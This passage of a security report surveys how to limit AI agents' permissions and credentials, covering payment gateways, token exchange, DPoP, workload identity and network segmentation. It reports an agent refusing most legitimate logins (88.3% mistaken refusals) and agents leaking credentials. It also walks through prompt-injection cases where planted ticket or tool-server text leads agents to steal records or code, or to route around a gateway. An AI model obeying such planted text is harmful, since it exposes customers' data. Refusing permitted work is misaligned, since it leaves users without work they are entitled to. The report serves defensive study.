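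On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It stopped seven calls that attackers' text had prompted, but no attack had fully succeeded without it on either model, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash. In runs without an attack, it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced task completion from 100% to 80% for both models. A single blocked payment made that difference, so the number of tasks must have been very small.

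Without a defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time in Progent's tests on GPT-4o and never in Kodathala's test of the gateway. The test sets differ, but AgentDojo's standard attacks may now be too weak to show what a defence adds to a recent model. Kodathala also did not compare the gateway with Progent, so it is unclear how much security the separate machine adds beyond the rules.

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in command, file and web tools enabled in two agent programs, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. A company would have to disable these tools or block every route out of the agent's machine except the gateway.

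### Permissions that shrink or expire

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses sequences of calls that are each permitted but together exceed the user's request. For example, a user asks an assistant to find free times in a calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the user's email for context, notices a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. The company allows the assistant to use all three tools, so every call passes when checked separately, even though the user asked only for free times.

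The RAC checker starts from a grant that lists what the session may do, for what purpose and with which data. After each accepted call, it keeps only the permissions that fall within both the remaining grant and the limits on what may follow that call. Permissions can therefore shrink during a session but never grow, whereas MCP adds new scopes to old ones. A later call may use a piece of data only if the grant lists it or an accepted earlier call produced it.

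The researchers built 1,248 workflows, 1,008 of which should be stopped. RAC missed none of these, while the best simpler method missed 509. But the researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules that RAC enforces, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules. The test doesn't measure whether those rules suit real work.

Another test used 300 workflows planned by a language model that had not been told about RAC. RAC stopped 207 of the 223 improper steps it encountered (92.8%), compared with 163 of 237 (68.8%) for the best alternative. These figures exclude steps where the right answer was debatable, which are probably the hard ones. In a replay of 29 steps on a real MCP file server, RAC prevented all five unsafe file operations that took place without it. The check took less than 0.4 milliseconds in 99% of steps, but the program kept its records in memory,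 and permanent storage would add time.

RAC depends on the original grant being correct. It also rejects some harmless work, such as a summary of two reports that the user is allowed to read separately, because it traces each step back to a single earlier step. The support agent may have this problem whenever it combines a ticket with a customer record.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, under which an agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each loan uses up units from a budget that refills slowly. A ceiling forbids certain combinations regardless of the remaining budget, for example reading untrusted text together with reading sensitive data and being able to change things or send data out. The ceiling also counts permissions that the agent has already returned, since the agent may remember what it read.

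The cost per minute is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), summed over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The combination has three elements, so *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two.

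In one example, a coding agent may always read public issues, which are untrusted text. Borrowing read access to the public code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in a second element, so the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions uses 93 units, including a small addition for its second request. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

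The example then describes an agent that obeys a planted instruction to collect the user's private code. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the ceiling blocks the public code change that would have leaked their contents. The budget alone would not have prevented the leak, since an agent can copy a file in seconds.

These numbers come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, and the researchers have not built a prototype. Nobody knows whether agents would choose cheaper permissions when they see the prices. The earlier experiment with tools labelled by privilege is not encouraging, because for most models the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools.

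### Keeping the secret out of the model's text

Models do not reliably protect credentials. *CredLeakBench* (2026) reports that agents directed to log in gave credentials to unauthorized recipients in 19.9% to 76.7% of runs, depending on the model. When the agents worked autonomously, every model leaked less but refused more legitimate logins. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its rate of mistaken refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, so it was safer mostly because it refused most logins.

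An agent can also leak a credential without an attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent that reads a password while it repairs a database connection. Later in the same conversation, the user asks for an onboarding document that includes the database's address, and the agent copies the working password into the document.

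A secret broker prevents an agent from leaking credentials by holding them and making the authenticated requests itself. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that gives the agent a temporary permit for one kind of request, to one address and in a fixed format. Their test prompts tried to get the agent to reveal a key for a web service. The two comparison systems, which gave the agent the key, leaked it in every trial, and the broker never did. The trials used scripts with fixed prompts, so the 100% leak rate does not apply to agents in general.

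The same researchers found that no system leaked a remote-login key, and no system made an unauthorized request in any trial. Those tests therefore show no benefit from the broker, which added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) examined Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by their employer. The agent's code receives the names of connections to outside services, but no keys. When the code sends a request to a connection's registered address, the vault adds the key without exposing it to the code.

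On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the isolated environment where agents' code runs. One had a connection to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. Each consisted of fixed probes with an expected result that the researchers had set beforehand, and all 16 security probes gave that result:

- A request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user, although the code supplied no key.
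- None of the 20 environment variables looked like a credential, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed.
- Three services that send back whatever they receive returned no key.
- A request to OpenAI, for which the code had no connection, failed for lack of authentication.
- Requests to two cloud providers' metadata services, which can give out a machine's own credentials, had no answer after six seconds.

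The connection to FRED failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, and FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not get FRED's data. The researchers scored this separately from the security probes, as a sign that storing keys centrally does not ensure that each connection is set up correctly.

The researchers tested whether code inside the environment could find the credential in places they knew to check. They did not try to manipulate a model into revealing or misusing a key, and they did not test redirected requests or a registered service that turns hostile. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts its keys or separates its customers. The study had no comparison without the vault and gives no leak rates.

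The researchers judged that the vault left two dangers unresolved. They scored each of eight threats out of 25 by multiplying likelihood by impact. With the vault, the score for pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, the score for planted instructions fell from 25 to 12, and the score for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but they fit the earlier distinction between leaks and misuse. If the company with five agents moved its shared key into such a vault, no agent could leak the key, but all five could still use it.

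### Useful agents and narrow permissions

Broad permissions often go unused, at least outside agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These findings are some evidence against the central objection to least privilege for agents, which is that an agent needs broad permissions to be useful and nobody can list its needs in advance. Some of the unused permissions may be for emergencies, but that is a better reason to make them quick to obtain than to leave them in place all year.

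It is hard to predict which permissions a task will need. PAuth interrupted the user in 29 of 100 tasks because the request did not specify everything. Kodathala's list of known payees failed on a new payee, and a company's finance department would encounter new payees every week. The best-tested solution is to let permissions change during the task, since Progent was both more secure and more useful with changing rules than with fixed ones. But most of these benchmark tasks are short. In Sharma and colleagues' set, only 26 of the 100 tasks needed five or more tool calls, and an agent that works for hours will discover that it needs many more permissions along the way.

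Several designs leave hard cases to a person. MCP asks the user to approve new scopes, Progent wider permissions, and PAuth unexpected calls. One vendor's users approved 93% of such requests, as noted above. People may review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, which is the argument for Progent's 6%, but these experiments simulated approvers who were either always careless or always careful. Parkinson and colleagues leave user studies with malicious requests to future work. Until somebody runs them, the claim that narrow permissions and occasional approvals keep agents safe and useful depends on an untested assumption about how people handle approval requests.

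An agent can also do harm with the few permissions it keeps. For example, a stranger's ticket could tell the support agent to include another customer's address and phone number in its reply. The agent's three permissions allow this because it needs to read customer records and write tickets. Nobody has tested the designs on this case, but their rules suggest what each would do.

| Restriction | The theft | Ordinary replies |
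|---|---|---|
| Token scopes | Allowed | Allowed |
| PAuth | The employee sees a request to read the wrong customer's record | The employee has to approve each reply |
| Progent | Blocked if the rules name the customer who wrote the ticket | Allowed if the rules are right |
| aiAuthZ | Allowed if the employee whose request is active may read all records | Allowed |
| RAC | Blocked if the grant covers only that customer's record | Possibly blocked, because they combine two sources |
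| Elastic least privilege | Refused by the ceiling | Refused by the same ceiling |
| Secret broker | Allowed | Allowed |

The ceiling blocks ordinary replies because it forbids combining the support agent's only three permissions, which are to read strangers' text, read private data and write where strangers can read. Parkinson and colleagues would require an approved exception for each use, or a trusted step that cleans the data before passing it to a separate session. The company could use one agent to read tickets and another to look up records, with a program between them that passes on only the ticket's customer number. The program would have to take that number from the ticket system, not from the ticket's text, because a stranger wrote the text.

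Restricting access to individual records would help more than removing more of the agent's tools, since the agent needs all three permissions for its work. A limit on the number of calls, which aiAuthZ includes, would not prevent the theft of one record but could keep an attacker from copying all of them. Narrow permissions still keep the attacker out of the cloud console, which accounts for most of the benefit in the exposure calculation for separate accounts.

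An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not address attacks that change only what an agent writes, such as the planted text that led a review agent to approve flawed code.

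## Verifying every call between services

The restrictions in those tests mostly work on the agent's side of a call. The service at the other end usually sees only a credential, so it has little to check when several agents share one. Under zero trust, a service checks identity and permission on every request, whatever network it comes from. Saltzer and Schroeder called the same principle complete mediation in 1975. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents and argue that a system should decide on permission at each tool call, not just once when the agent receives a broad credential.

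When the support agent's search reaches the ticket system, four questions need an answer:

- Which person is the program acting for?
- Which program is acting?
- Did the issuer make this token for this service?
- Does the caller hold the secret key that belongs to the token?

A service cannot answer any of these questions from the company's shared key, which proves only that the caller has a copy of it. Even good answers to all four don't settle whether the action is allowed, since an agent may hold a valid token but lack the authority for a specific request, as Surapani and colleagues note. But a service that cannot identify the caller has no basis for making that decision.

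### Exchanging the employee's token

The ticket tool server may not forward the agent's token, so it needs another one that still names the employee. In 2020 Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined a standard request for trading one token for another. With the sample token from the start of the report, the exchange would run as follows:

1. At 09:20 the support agent calls the ticket tool server with employee 417's token, and the server validates it.
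2. The tool server sends a request to the company's authorization server and proves its own identity. It encloses the employee's token as the subject token and a token of its own as the actor token. It names the ticket system as the target and asks for permission to read tickets, since the call is a search.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the tool server may act for employee 417 at the ticket system. It then issues a new token that lasts one minute.
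4. The tool server presents the new token to the ticket system.

| Field | Token from the support agent | New token for the ticket system |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | the company's login service | the company's login service |
| Subject | employee 417 | employee 417 |
| Client | support-agent | ticket-tool-server |
| Actor | none | ticket tool server, and before it the support agent |
| Audience | ticket tool server | ticket system |
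| Scope | tickets:read tickets:write | tickets:read |
| Valid | 09:00 to 10:00 | 09:20 to 09:21 |

Someone who steals the new token can read tickets at one system, as one employee, for less than a minute.

The standard distinguishes delegation, as in this example, from impersonation, in which the new token names only the employee. Under impersonation, the ticket system cannot tell the tool server from the employee, and its log will attribute the agent's actions to employee 417. A client that sends no actor token can get only impersonation. If a client does send one, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties.

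The ticket system may base its decision on the employee and on the current actor, which is the tool server. The standard forbids services from using earlier actors, such as the support agent, in access decisions. The support agent's name therefore helps an investigator, but the ticket system cannot refuse a call because of it. If the company wants the support agent to have fewer rights than the coding agent at the same tool server, either the authorization server has to apply that rule when it issues the token or the tool server has to apply it when the call arrives.

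Token exchange does prevent employees from using an agent's permissions to get around their own limits. In the earlier scenario, a developer without access to a repository got the code by asking the company's agent for it. An exchanged token would identify the developer, so the code host would reject the request.

It also limits what an intruder gains by taking over the tool server, though less completely. The intruder can repeat the exchange until employee 417's token expires at 10:00, and can do the same with the token of any other employee who calls in the meantime. With a service account, the intruder wouldn't have to wait for an employee to call.

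Much of this protection depends on how the company sets up its authorization server. The standard allows a narrower token but doesn't require one. It leaves client authentication to the operator and warns that without it, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. A client that names several target services and several scopes requests every scope at every service. Cancelling the employee's token does not automatically cancel tokens already obtained with it, which is a good reason to have those tokens expire after a minute.

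Standards are less settled for longer delegation chains. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path over several exchanges. Both are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted. Until something like them is in use, a company whose agents call other agents has to trust whichever authorization server issued the last token to have recorded the chain correctly.

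### A stolen token without its key

Suppose the support agent writes its web request headers, including the employee's token, to a debugging log, and an outsider copies the log at 09:10. If the token is a bearer token, the outsider has fifty minutes to read and change tickets as employee 417, and the audience check doesn't prevent this.

A sender-constrained token prevents this. One common method is DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), an IETF standard from 2023. The agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each call, the agent sends a proof, which is a short signed statement containing the web address, the request method, the time, a unique ID and a fingerprint of the token. The outsider has the token but cannot sign a new proof without the private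 key, so the tool server rejects the call.

The log also contains old proofs, because agents send them in the headers too. The tool server accepts a proof only for a short time after the agent signs it, and it can refuse a proof whose serial number it has already seen. Checking serial numbers is optional in many set-ups, but it matters more than usual under MCP. A proof covers the address and method of a request but not its content, and MCP sends every tool call to the same address by the same method. Someone who captured a fresh proof for a ticket search could attach it to a call that changes a ticket.

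With mutual TLS, the other method, the agent and the server both present certificates when an encrypted connection opens, whereas normally only the server does. The agent also proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate, and the token carries that certificate's fingerprint. The agent doesn't have to sign each call. However, many companies end the encrypted connection at a load balancer in front of their servers, and the load balancer must then pass the agent's certificate to the tool server in a way the server can rely on.

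Neither method helps if the thief takes the key along with the token. Salesloft kept its customers' Drift tokens in a cloud environment that the intruder entered. With sender-constrained tokens, the intruder would also have needed Drift's private keys, so the outcome would have depended on whether those keys were stored there too. Keys in secure hardware cannot be copied, but malicious code on the same machine may still be able to use the hardware to sign requests. According to *Agent Authenticator*, most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process made the request.

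### Workload identity

Token exchange and sender-constrained tokens both leave open how the tool server and the support agent first prove their identities to the authorization server. If each uses a password in a settings file, the company has only moved its static key to a new place.

Workload identity removes that password. The best-known specification is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which companies usually run through a program called SPIRE:

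1. An administrator registers a name, such as support-agent, and the properties a program must have to receive it, for example a particular software package running under a particular account.
2. When the support agent starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for its identity. It presents no secret.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares that process with the registered properties.
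4. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate or signed token with its name, and the helper renews it before it expires.

The certificate can also be used for mutual TLS, so the same key identifies the program and protects its tokens. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only one, SPIFFE and the related IETF work, as production-ready, though they note that it covers identity and not permission. It authenticates a running process but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

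How much the company gains depends on how it registers its agents. If all five run from the same software package under the same account, they may all match one entry and receive one name. They would then still share an identity, as they did under the shared service account, though with better cryptography. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a preview feature to address this problem. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, it lets a company distinguish agents that operate under the same role, use their individual identities in access rules and attribute each action in the audit log. So far, the feature supports two of Amazon's platforms for running programs.

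Workload identity also suits an agent that runs overnight. No employee has delegated anything to it, so the token names only the program, and the program's own permissions are the only limit on what it can do. Those permissions were too broad in the UNC6426 case, where AWS accepted a genuine identity whose role could create administrators.

### Login systems that decide which services an agent may reach

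When an employee connects an agent to an outside service in the usual way, the company's login system records only that the employee signed in. The service then gives the agent an access token without involving the login system. In SC Media's *No more blind trust*, Aaron Parecki of Okta calls this a "massive blind spot". An administrator may have no list of which agents can access what.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose to route the connection through the login system. Okta sells the approach as Cross App Access, and the token at its centre is called an ID-JAG. Suppose the sales agent needs customer records that an outside company hosts:

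1. The employee signs in to the sales agent through the company's login system, which gives the agent an identity token.
2. The agent sends this token back to the login system and names the customer-record service. This is a token exchange like the earlier one.
3. The login system checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues an ID-JAG, a signed statement addressed to that service's authorization server. It names the employee and the agent's client ID.
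4. The agent presents the ID-JAG to the service's authorization server, which already trusts the login system for single sign-on. That server applies its own rules and issues an ordinary access token.

Because the employee never sees a consent page, some of the deceptive approval requests described earlier no longer work, and employees are spared prompts they tend to accept unread. An administrator decides instead, for whole connections at a time, and may never hear about a particular task. The service's authorization server still controls its own tokens and may grant less access than the ID-JAG requests, or none.

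The proposal has two limits for agents. The ID-JAG must contain the agent's client ID, but the separate field that names an actor is optional, so five agents that share one client registration remain indistinguishable. The exchange also starts from an employee's sign-in, so it doesn't fit jobs that don't run on an employee's behalf. *Agent Authenticator* adds that an ID-JAG includes no evidence about the agent's key or the environment it runs in.

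### The state of the standards

| Mechanism | What it establishes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The user and, optionally, the acting program | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Tokens bound by mutual TLS | The caller holds the key | IETF standard since 2020 |
| DPoP | The caller holds the key | IETF standard since 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Which program is running | Published specification, in production use |
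| ID-JAG | The company permits this agent to reach this service | Draft of an IETF working group |
| Actor profile and actor chains | The path of delegation | Individual drafts |
| AIMS | How the existing pieces fit together for agents | Draft of an IETF working group |
| Agent Authenticator | The agent's key, its environment and a person's approval | Design on paper |

The fourth revision of the ID-JAG draft is dated 21 May 2026 and was set to expire on 22 November. *Agent Authenticator* still cited it as work in progress in November. In the message announcing the revision, Parecki (2026) credited some of the changes to developers who were already building parts of the specification. According to Zuplo, MCP's extension for enterprise-managed authorization, which uses ID-JAG, became stable on 18 June 2026. Vendors are therefore shipping products based on a draft that the IETF working group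 can still change.

ID-JAG is a specialized form of a broader IETF draft on carrying identity from one organization's systems to another's. The broader draft had reached version 14 by June, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. The same list includes transaction tokens, which preserve a request's context as the request passes through a chain of services within one organization.

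The broadest IETF document specifically about agents is AIMS (AI identity management system), by Kasselman and colleagues. It treats an agent as a workload and combines workload identity, OAuth and a standard way for services to notify each other about revoked access. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission whose security sections were not yet written. By November, a working group had adopted it.

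The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on the identity of software and AI agents. The paper has five areas of focus, and Otsuka and colleagues call it "directional" because it gives no guidance on implementation. In November, *Agent Authenticator* could cite only that paper and a summary of the comments on it. A separate NIST body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. A company that wants to verify its agents' calls this winter will have to combine the older standards itself.

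### Proofs about OAuth and their assumptions

Researchers have checked OAuth more rigorously than anything built specifically for agents. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Fett, Küsters and Schmitz built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers and tried to prove that an attacker could not get another user's data or sign in as that user. They found four attacks instead, including the mix-up attack and one in which a login server that used the wrong kind of redirect passed the user's password to the client. After repairing the protocol, they proved that it had the properties they had defined. The repair for the mix-up attack is essentially the issuer comparison that MCP added ten years later.

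A proof of this kind assumes that the cryptography is sound, that the developers followed the recommended practices, and that the authorization server, client and browser are honest. It covers OAuth's original ways of getting a token, including the client credentials grant behind many service accounts, but not token exchange, which came four years after the proof. An agent that obeys malicious instructions planted in a ticket still counts as honest in the model, because it follows every step of the protocol correctly.

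A stolen sender-constrained token can still expose data, even if the thief cannot use it directly. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters, 2019) describes such an attack on a hardened version of OAuth for banking. The attacker has a stolen token and runs an authorization server that the rightful client also uses. This server gives the stolen token to the client as if it had just issued it. The client then uses the token with its own key, and the attacker, signed in to the client as an ordinary user, sees the victim's data. An agent gateway with many users and many authorization servers resembles this situation. MCP's rule that an agent must send a tool server only tokens from that server's own authorization server should block the attack if the gateway enforces it.

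The newer proposals for agents have no comparable proof. The analysis in *Agent Authenticator* is informal, with formal modelling planned, and the draft on "cryptographically verifiable" actor chains has not yet passed through IETF review.

### Delay and revocation in a prototype

Every exchange needs at least one extra round trip over the network. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) reports the delay in a set-up that combined Okta's login system with Amazon's platform for agents. Okta issued a single-use ID-JAG that expired after five minutes, and Amazon's identity service exchanged it for a five-minute access token that named both the user and the agent. The agent's code never received the credentials. The procedure added about 0.6 seconds, or 2%, to a request that took about 30 seconds.

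The exchange adds only a small percentage because language models are slow. It would add a much larger percentage to a short database lookup that needed a fresh exchange each time. A client can reuse the access token for five minutes, though, so an agent that calls the same service repeatedly in that time needs only one exchange. AI agents wrote the article, which doesn't give the number of runs, and both companies sell the products in the test.

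After an administrator removed a user's right to use the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and tokens already issued expired in under five minutes. By comparison, Composio took two days to delete its older API keys after its breach. Five minutes can still be too long, since the intruder at Cloudflare copied the text of the support cases in less time than that. Faster revocation would require the service to check each token with the issuer, or to receive a notice when the issuer cancels one.

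### Adoption

Okta introduced Cross App Access in June 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Okta Introduces Cross App Access to Secure AI Agents in Enterprise* (2025). A year later, SC Media counted 25 early adopters, 20 of them new, including makers of agents, business applications and gateways. Okta was the first supported provider, and MCP's development kits for two programming languages had the feature, with Python to follow. Okta's *Secure an imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent* lists the steps for securing an agent that runs on Amazon's platform. The open-source login system Keycloak added support for the same exchange in September 2026, as Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes, so a company no longer needs Okta to try it.

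At its annual conference around the start of December, Amazon also announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

These announcements, previews and lists of partners don't show how many companies have replaced a shared account with a verified identity, and the scans suggest that adoption is limited. Only about 30% of the remote tool servers that Zhou and colleagues found used OAuth, which every mechanism in this section except SPIFFE needs. ID-JAG also requires support from the agent's maker, the login system and the service's authorization server.

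### A passkey for agents

*Agent Authenticator*, the most ambitious design, combines most of these parts. It adapts passkeys, which let a person sign in with a key in secure hardware, for use by programs. Each agent gets a separate hardware-held key for each service, and DPoP binds the resulting access tokens to that key.

Two features go beyond the existing standards. First, a person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate that limits the agent's actions and the services it can use, and sets an expiry date. If the agent passes work to another agent, that agent's mandate can only be narrower. Second, the program around the model takes the service's address from the live connection, so text that deceives the model cannot get a signature for an attacker's site. A browser plays the same role when a person uses a passkey.

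The design also grades environments from level 0, where keys are ordinary files, to level 3, where hardware isolates the agent's code as well as its keys. A service could then require, say, level 2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a software package.

*Agent Authenticator* examines five incidents and concludes that its design would have blocked three and contained the other two. These are the designer's own expectations, and without a full implementation there are no measurements of the design's speed or of whether people read the approval requests. The plan starts with reference versions for Linux, Apple computers and one protected cloud environment. On a laptop, ordinary software checks that a request comes from the agent, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat that check.

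### Deceived agents, compromised issuers and static keys

Even if all of this works, every check still passes when the support agent reads the ticket from the earlier example, which asks for another customer's address. The token names employee 417, who is allowed to see that record, the support agent is genuine, the audience is right and the agent holds its key. Verification will help the company find out afterwards what happened, and the narrow scope will limit the damage to tickets and customer records, but only the rules on individual calls could have stopped the reply. Verification would not have stopped the GitHub attack by Invariant Labs either, because the user had access to the private repositories.

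Verification also doesn't protect against whoever controls the login service, who can issue a token naming any actor or employee. ID-JAG extends this power to outside services that accept the login service's statements, though each can still refuse. The Agent Authenticator design treats a compromised identity provider as out of scope, and the formal proofs assume an honest one. Short-lived tokens make the problem slightly worse in one respect, because agents that need a new token every few minutes will all stop if the issuer stops issuing them.

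The most common obstacle is a service that accepts only a static key. If the ticket system works this way, the company can verify the employee, the agent and the tool server, but the last call will still carry the same key for everyone. Amazon's new credential broker, in preview since 29 November, supplies API keys for services without OAuth. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に* (2026) explains that a program using OAuth receives only a short-lived token, while the long-lived credential stays inside the broker. The Agent Authenticator would also support older services through its own broker, which would keep the key away from the model and record such calls at one of the Authenticator's two lowest levels of assurance.

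## Micro-segmentation and the spread of an intrusion

A ticket system that accepts the same static key from everyone cannot tell callers apart, but the company can still decide which machines may connect to it. Micro-segmentation does this by dividing a network into small zones and allowing only listed connections between them. It is meant to limit lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first system they entered to others.

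### The guidance from NIST and CISA

According to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), programs inside a company's network should act as if an attacker were already present. Micro-segmentation is one of three approaches it describes, alongside rules based on identity and networks reconfigured by software. The company puts each resource, or a small group of related ones, on its own segment behind a gateway that decides whether to allow each request. Firewall software on the machines themselves can do the same job. NIST says the approach also needs a system for managing identities. NIST calls simple firewalls a "very poor choice" because they cost a lot to administer and adapt slowly.

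*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the example of a data center. A traditional network might put all the servers in one segment, where any infected laptop in the company could reach them. With micro-segmentation, a server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its job. More advanced versions base zones on workflows instead of the physical layout, and their gateways also check the requester's identity and device. CISA advises companies to work out how an intruder could bypass a segment, and to monitor any such route they cannot block.

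For a company with agents, this guidance leads to three rules:

- Each tool server has its own zone, and only the agents that use it can connect to it.
- Each agent and tool server can open connections only to listed destinations.
- Each service accepts a credential only from the known addresses of the program that holds it.

The zones stop an intruder in one tool server from connecting to the next. The lists of destinations make it harder to send stolen data out, and they would block the request forgery described earlier, in which a hostile server gets an agent to fetch an internal address. The address rule guards against an intruder using a copied key from another machine.

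Many agent systems do not restrict which network destinations they can reach. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis by the software company Docker in which 33% of MCP tools allowed unrestricted network access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that only some agents have even basic filtering, such as a list of permitted web addresses.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a stricter design for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent starts with no network access, and the company then opens routes only to the service that looks up domain names, a gateway that checks every tool call, and the language model. The tool servers sit behind the gateway and hold the credentials. The company has to list outside destinations by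 name because their numeric addresses often change.

In one worked example, a tool server changes its description months after the company approved it, so that agents will send it a secret. The gateway compares the description with a stored fingerprint and blocks the server. Even if that check failed, the server could not forward the secret to an arbitrary outside address. This protection works only if the company runs the tool server itself. If the vendor ran it, the agent's call would send the secret outside the company.

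### What an intruder in the ticket server can reach

The company with five agents and eight tool servers makes a small graph. Each agent and tool server is a point, and each connection that one may open to another is an arrow. On a shared network, the 13 points allow 13 × 12 = 156 arrows. The agents' jobs need only eleven:

- support to tickets and customer records
- sales to customer records and email
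- coding to code and tickets
- finance to payments, files and email
- operations to the cloud console and the database

Micro-segmentation removes the other 145 links, or 93%. The count excludes the links each tool server needs to its own business system and to the login service.

Suppose an intruder takes over the ticket server. On the shared network, the intruder can connect to the other seven tool servers and look for weaknesses in them. If the ticket server holds the company's shared key, the intruder can also use all twelve of the key's permissions. If the network allows only the listed connections, the ticket server cannot open a connection to any other tool server, and the intruder can use only two of the key's permissions from this machine, reading and writing tickets. The intruder may still send out a copy of the key, for instance inside a reply to an agent, and then only the address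 rule prevents its use elsewhere.

The intruder now controls the ticket server's replies and can also use them to get around the zones. The support and coding agents call that server, and instructions in a reply could lead the support agent to fetch customer records or the coding agent to change code, giving the intruder a path to two more tool servers. If the intruder could take over each server in turn, they could move from customer records through the sales agent to email, and from email through the finance agent to payments and files. Only the database and the cloud console would stay out of reach, because the operations agent shares no tools with the others.

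### An agent that connects to every zone

Suppose the company adds a general assistant that employees can ask about anything, and connects it to all eight tool servers. This adds eight arrows, for a total of 19 out of a possible 182, so the network still looks well divided. But the intruder in the ticket server can plant instructions in a reply to the assistant, and the assistant can call the cloud console.

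| Network | Other tool servers the intruder can connect to directly | In reach with one deceived agent | In reach if each server falls in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Listed connections only | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Listed connections and the assistant | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Every connection on this path is on the list, so the firewall allows them all. The intruder does not gain full control of the seven servers, because the assistant can do only what its tools and credentials permit. Even a read-only assistant could collect data from every zone, and the intruder could collect whatever the assistant included in its next call to the ticket server.

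*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* defines a property called context isolation that would prevent this. It requires that what an agent learns from one server not influence its behaviour towards another without explicit authorization. A general assistant almost inherently conflicts with this requirement, because employees want it to combine information from different systems.

A shared tool server can connect zones in the same way. In a scenario from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many agents use a popular community server that keeps returning the expected data but hides instructions in it. Some agents summarize the data for other agents, including agents at partner organizations, and pass on the instructions in their summaries.

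Podala Narasimha's design deals with the problem at the gateway, which is ordinary software with fixed rules. The gateway checks the tool and parameters of each call, so it can refuse a call that a firewall would let through. But it must connect to every tool server, which makes it the best-connected point on the graph. The Composio breach began in an internal tool that also had links to other systems.

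### Models of lateral movement

Most of the evidence on how well segmentation works comes from graphs like this one, but larger. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) used the host lists and firewall rules of two real organizations, a university and a life-care provider, to compare each segmented network with a flat one in which every machine could connect to every other.

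| | University | Life-care provider |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Allowed connections, flat network | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Allowed connections, segmented network | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs of machines with any path between them | 5.6% | 27.3% |

The last two rows differ for the same reason as the columns in the graph example. Segmentation removed nearly all the direct connections, but an intruder taking over one machine after another could still get from almost any machine at the university to almost any other. The average shortest path rose from one step to slightly more than two. Basta and colleagues traced the remaining paths to common management services, such as the user directory, backup and name lookup, which connect to nearly everything. The university had more of these services than the life-care provider. The company's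 login service also connects to nearly everything, and so would a general assistant.

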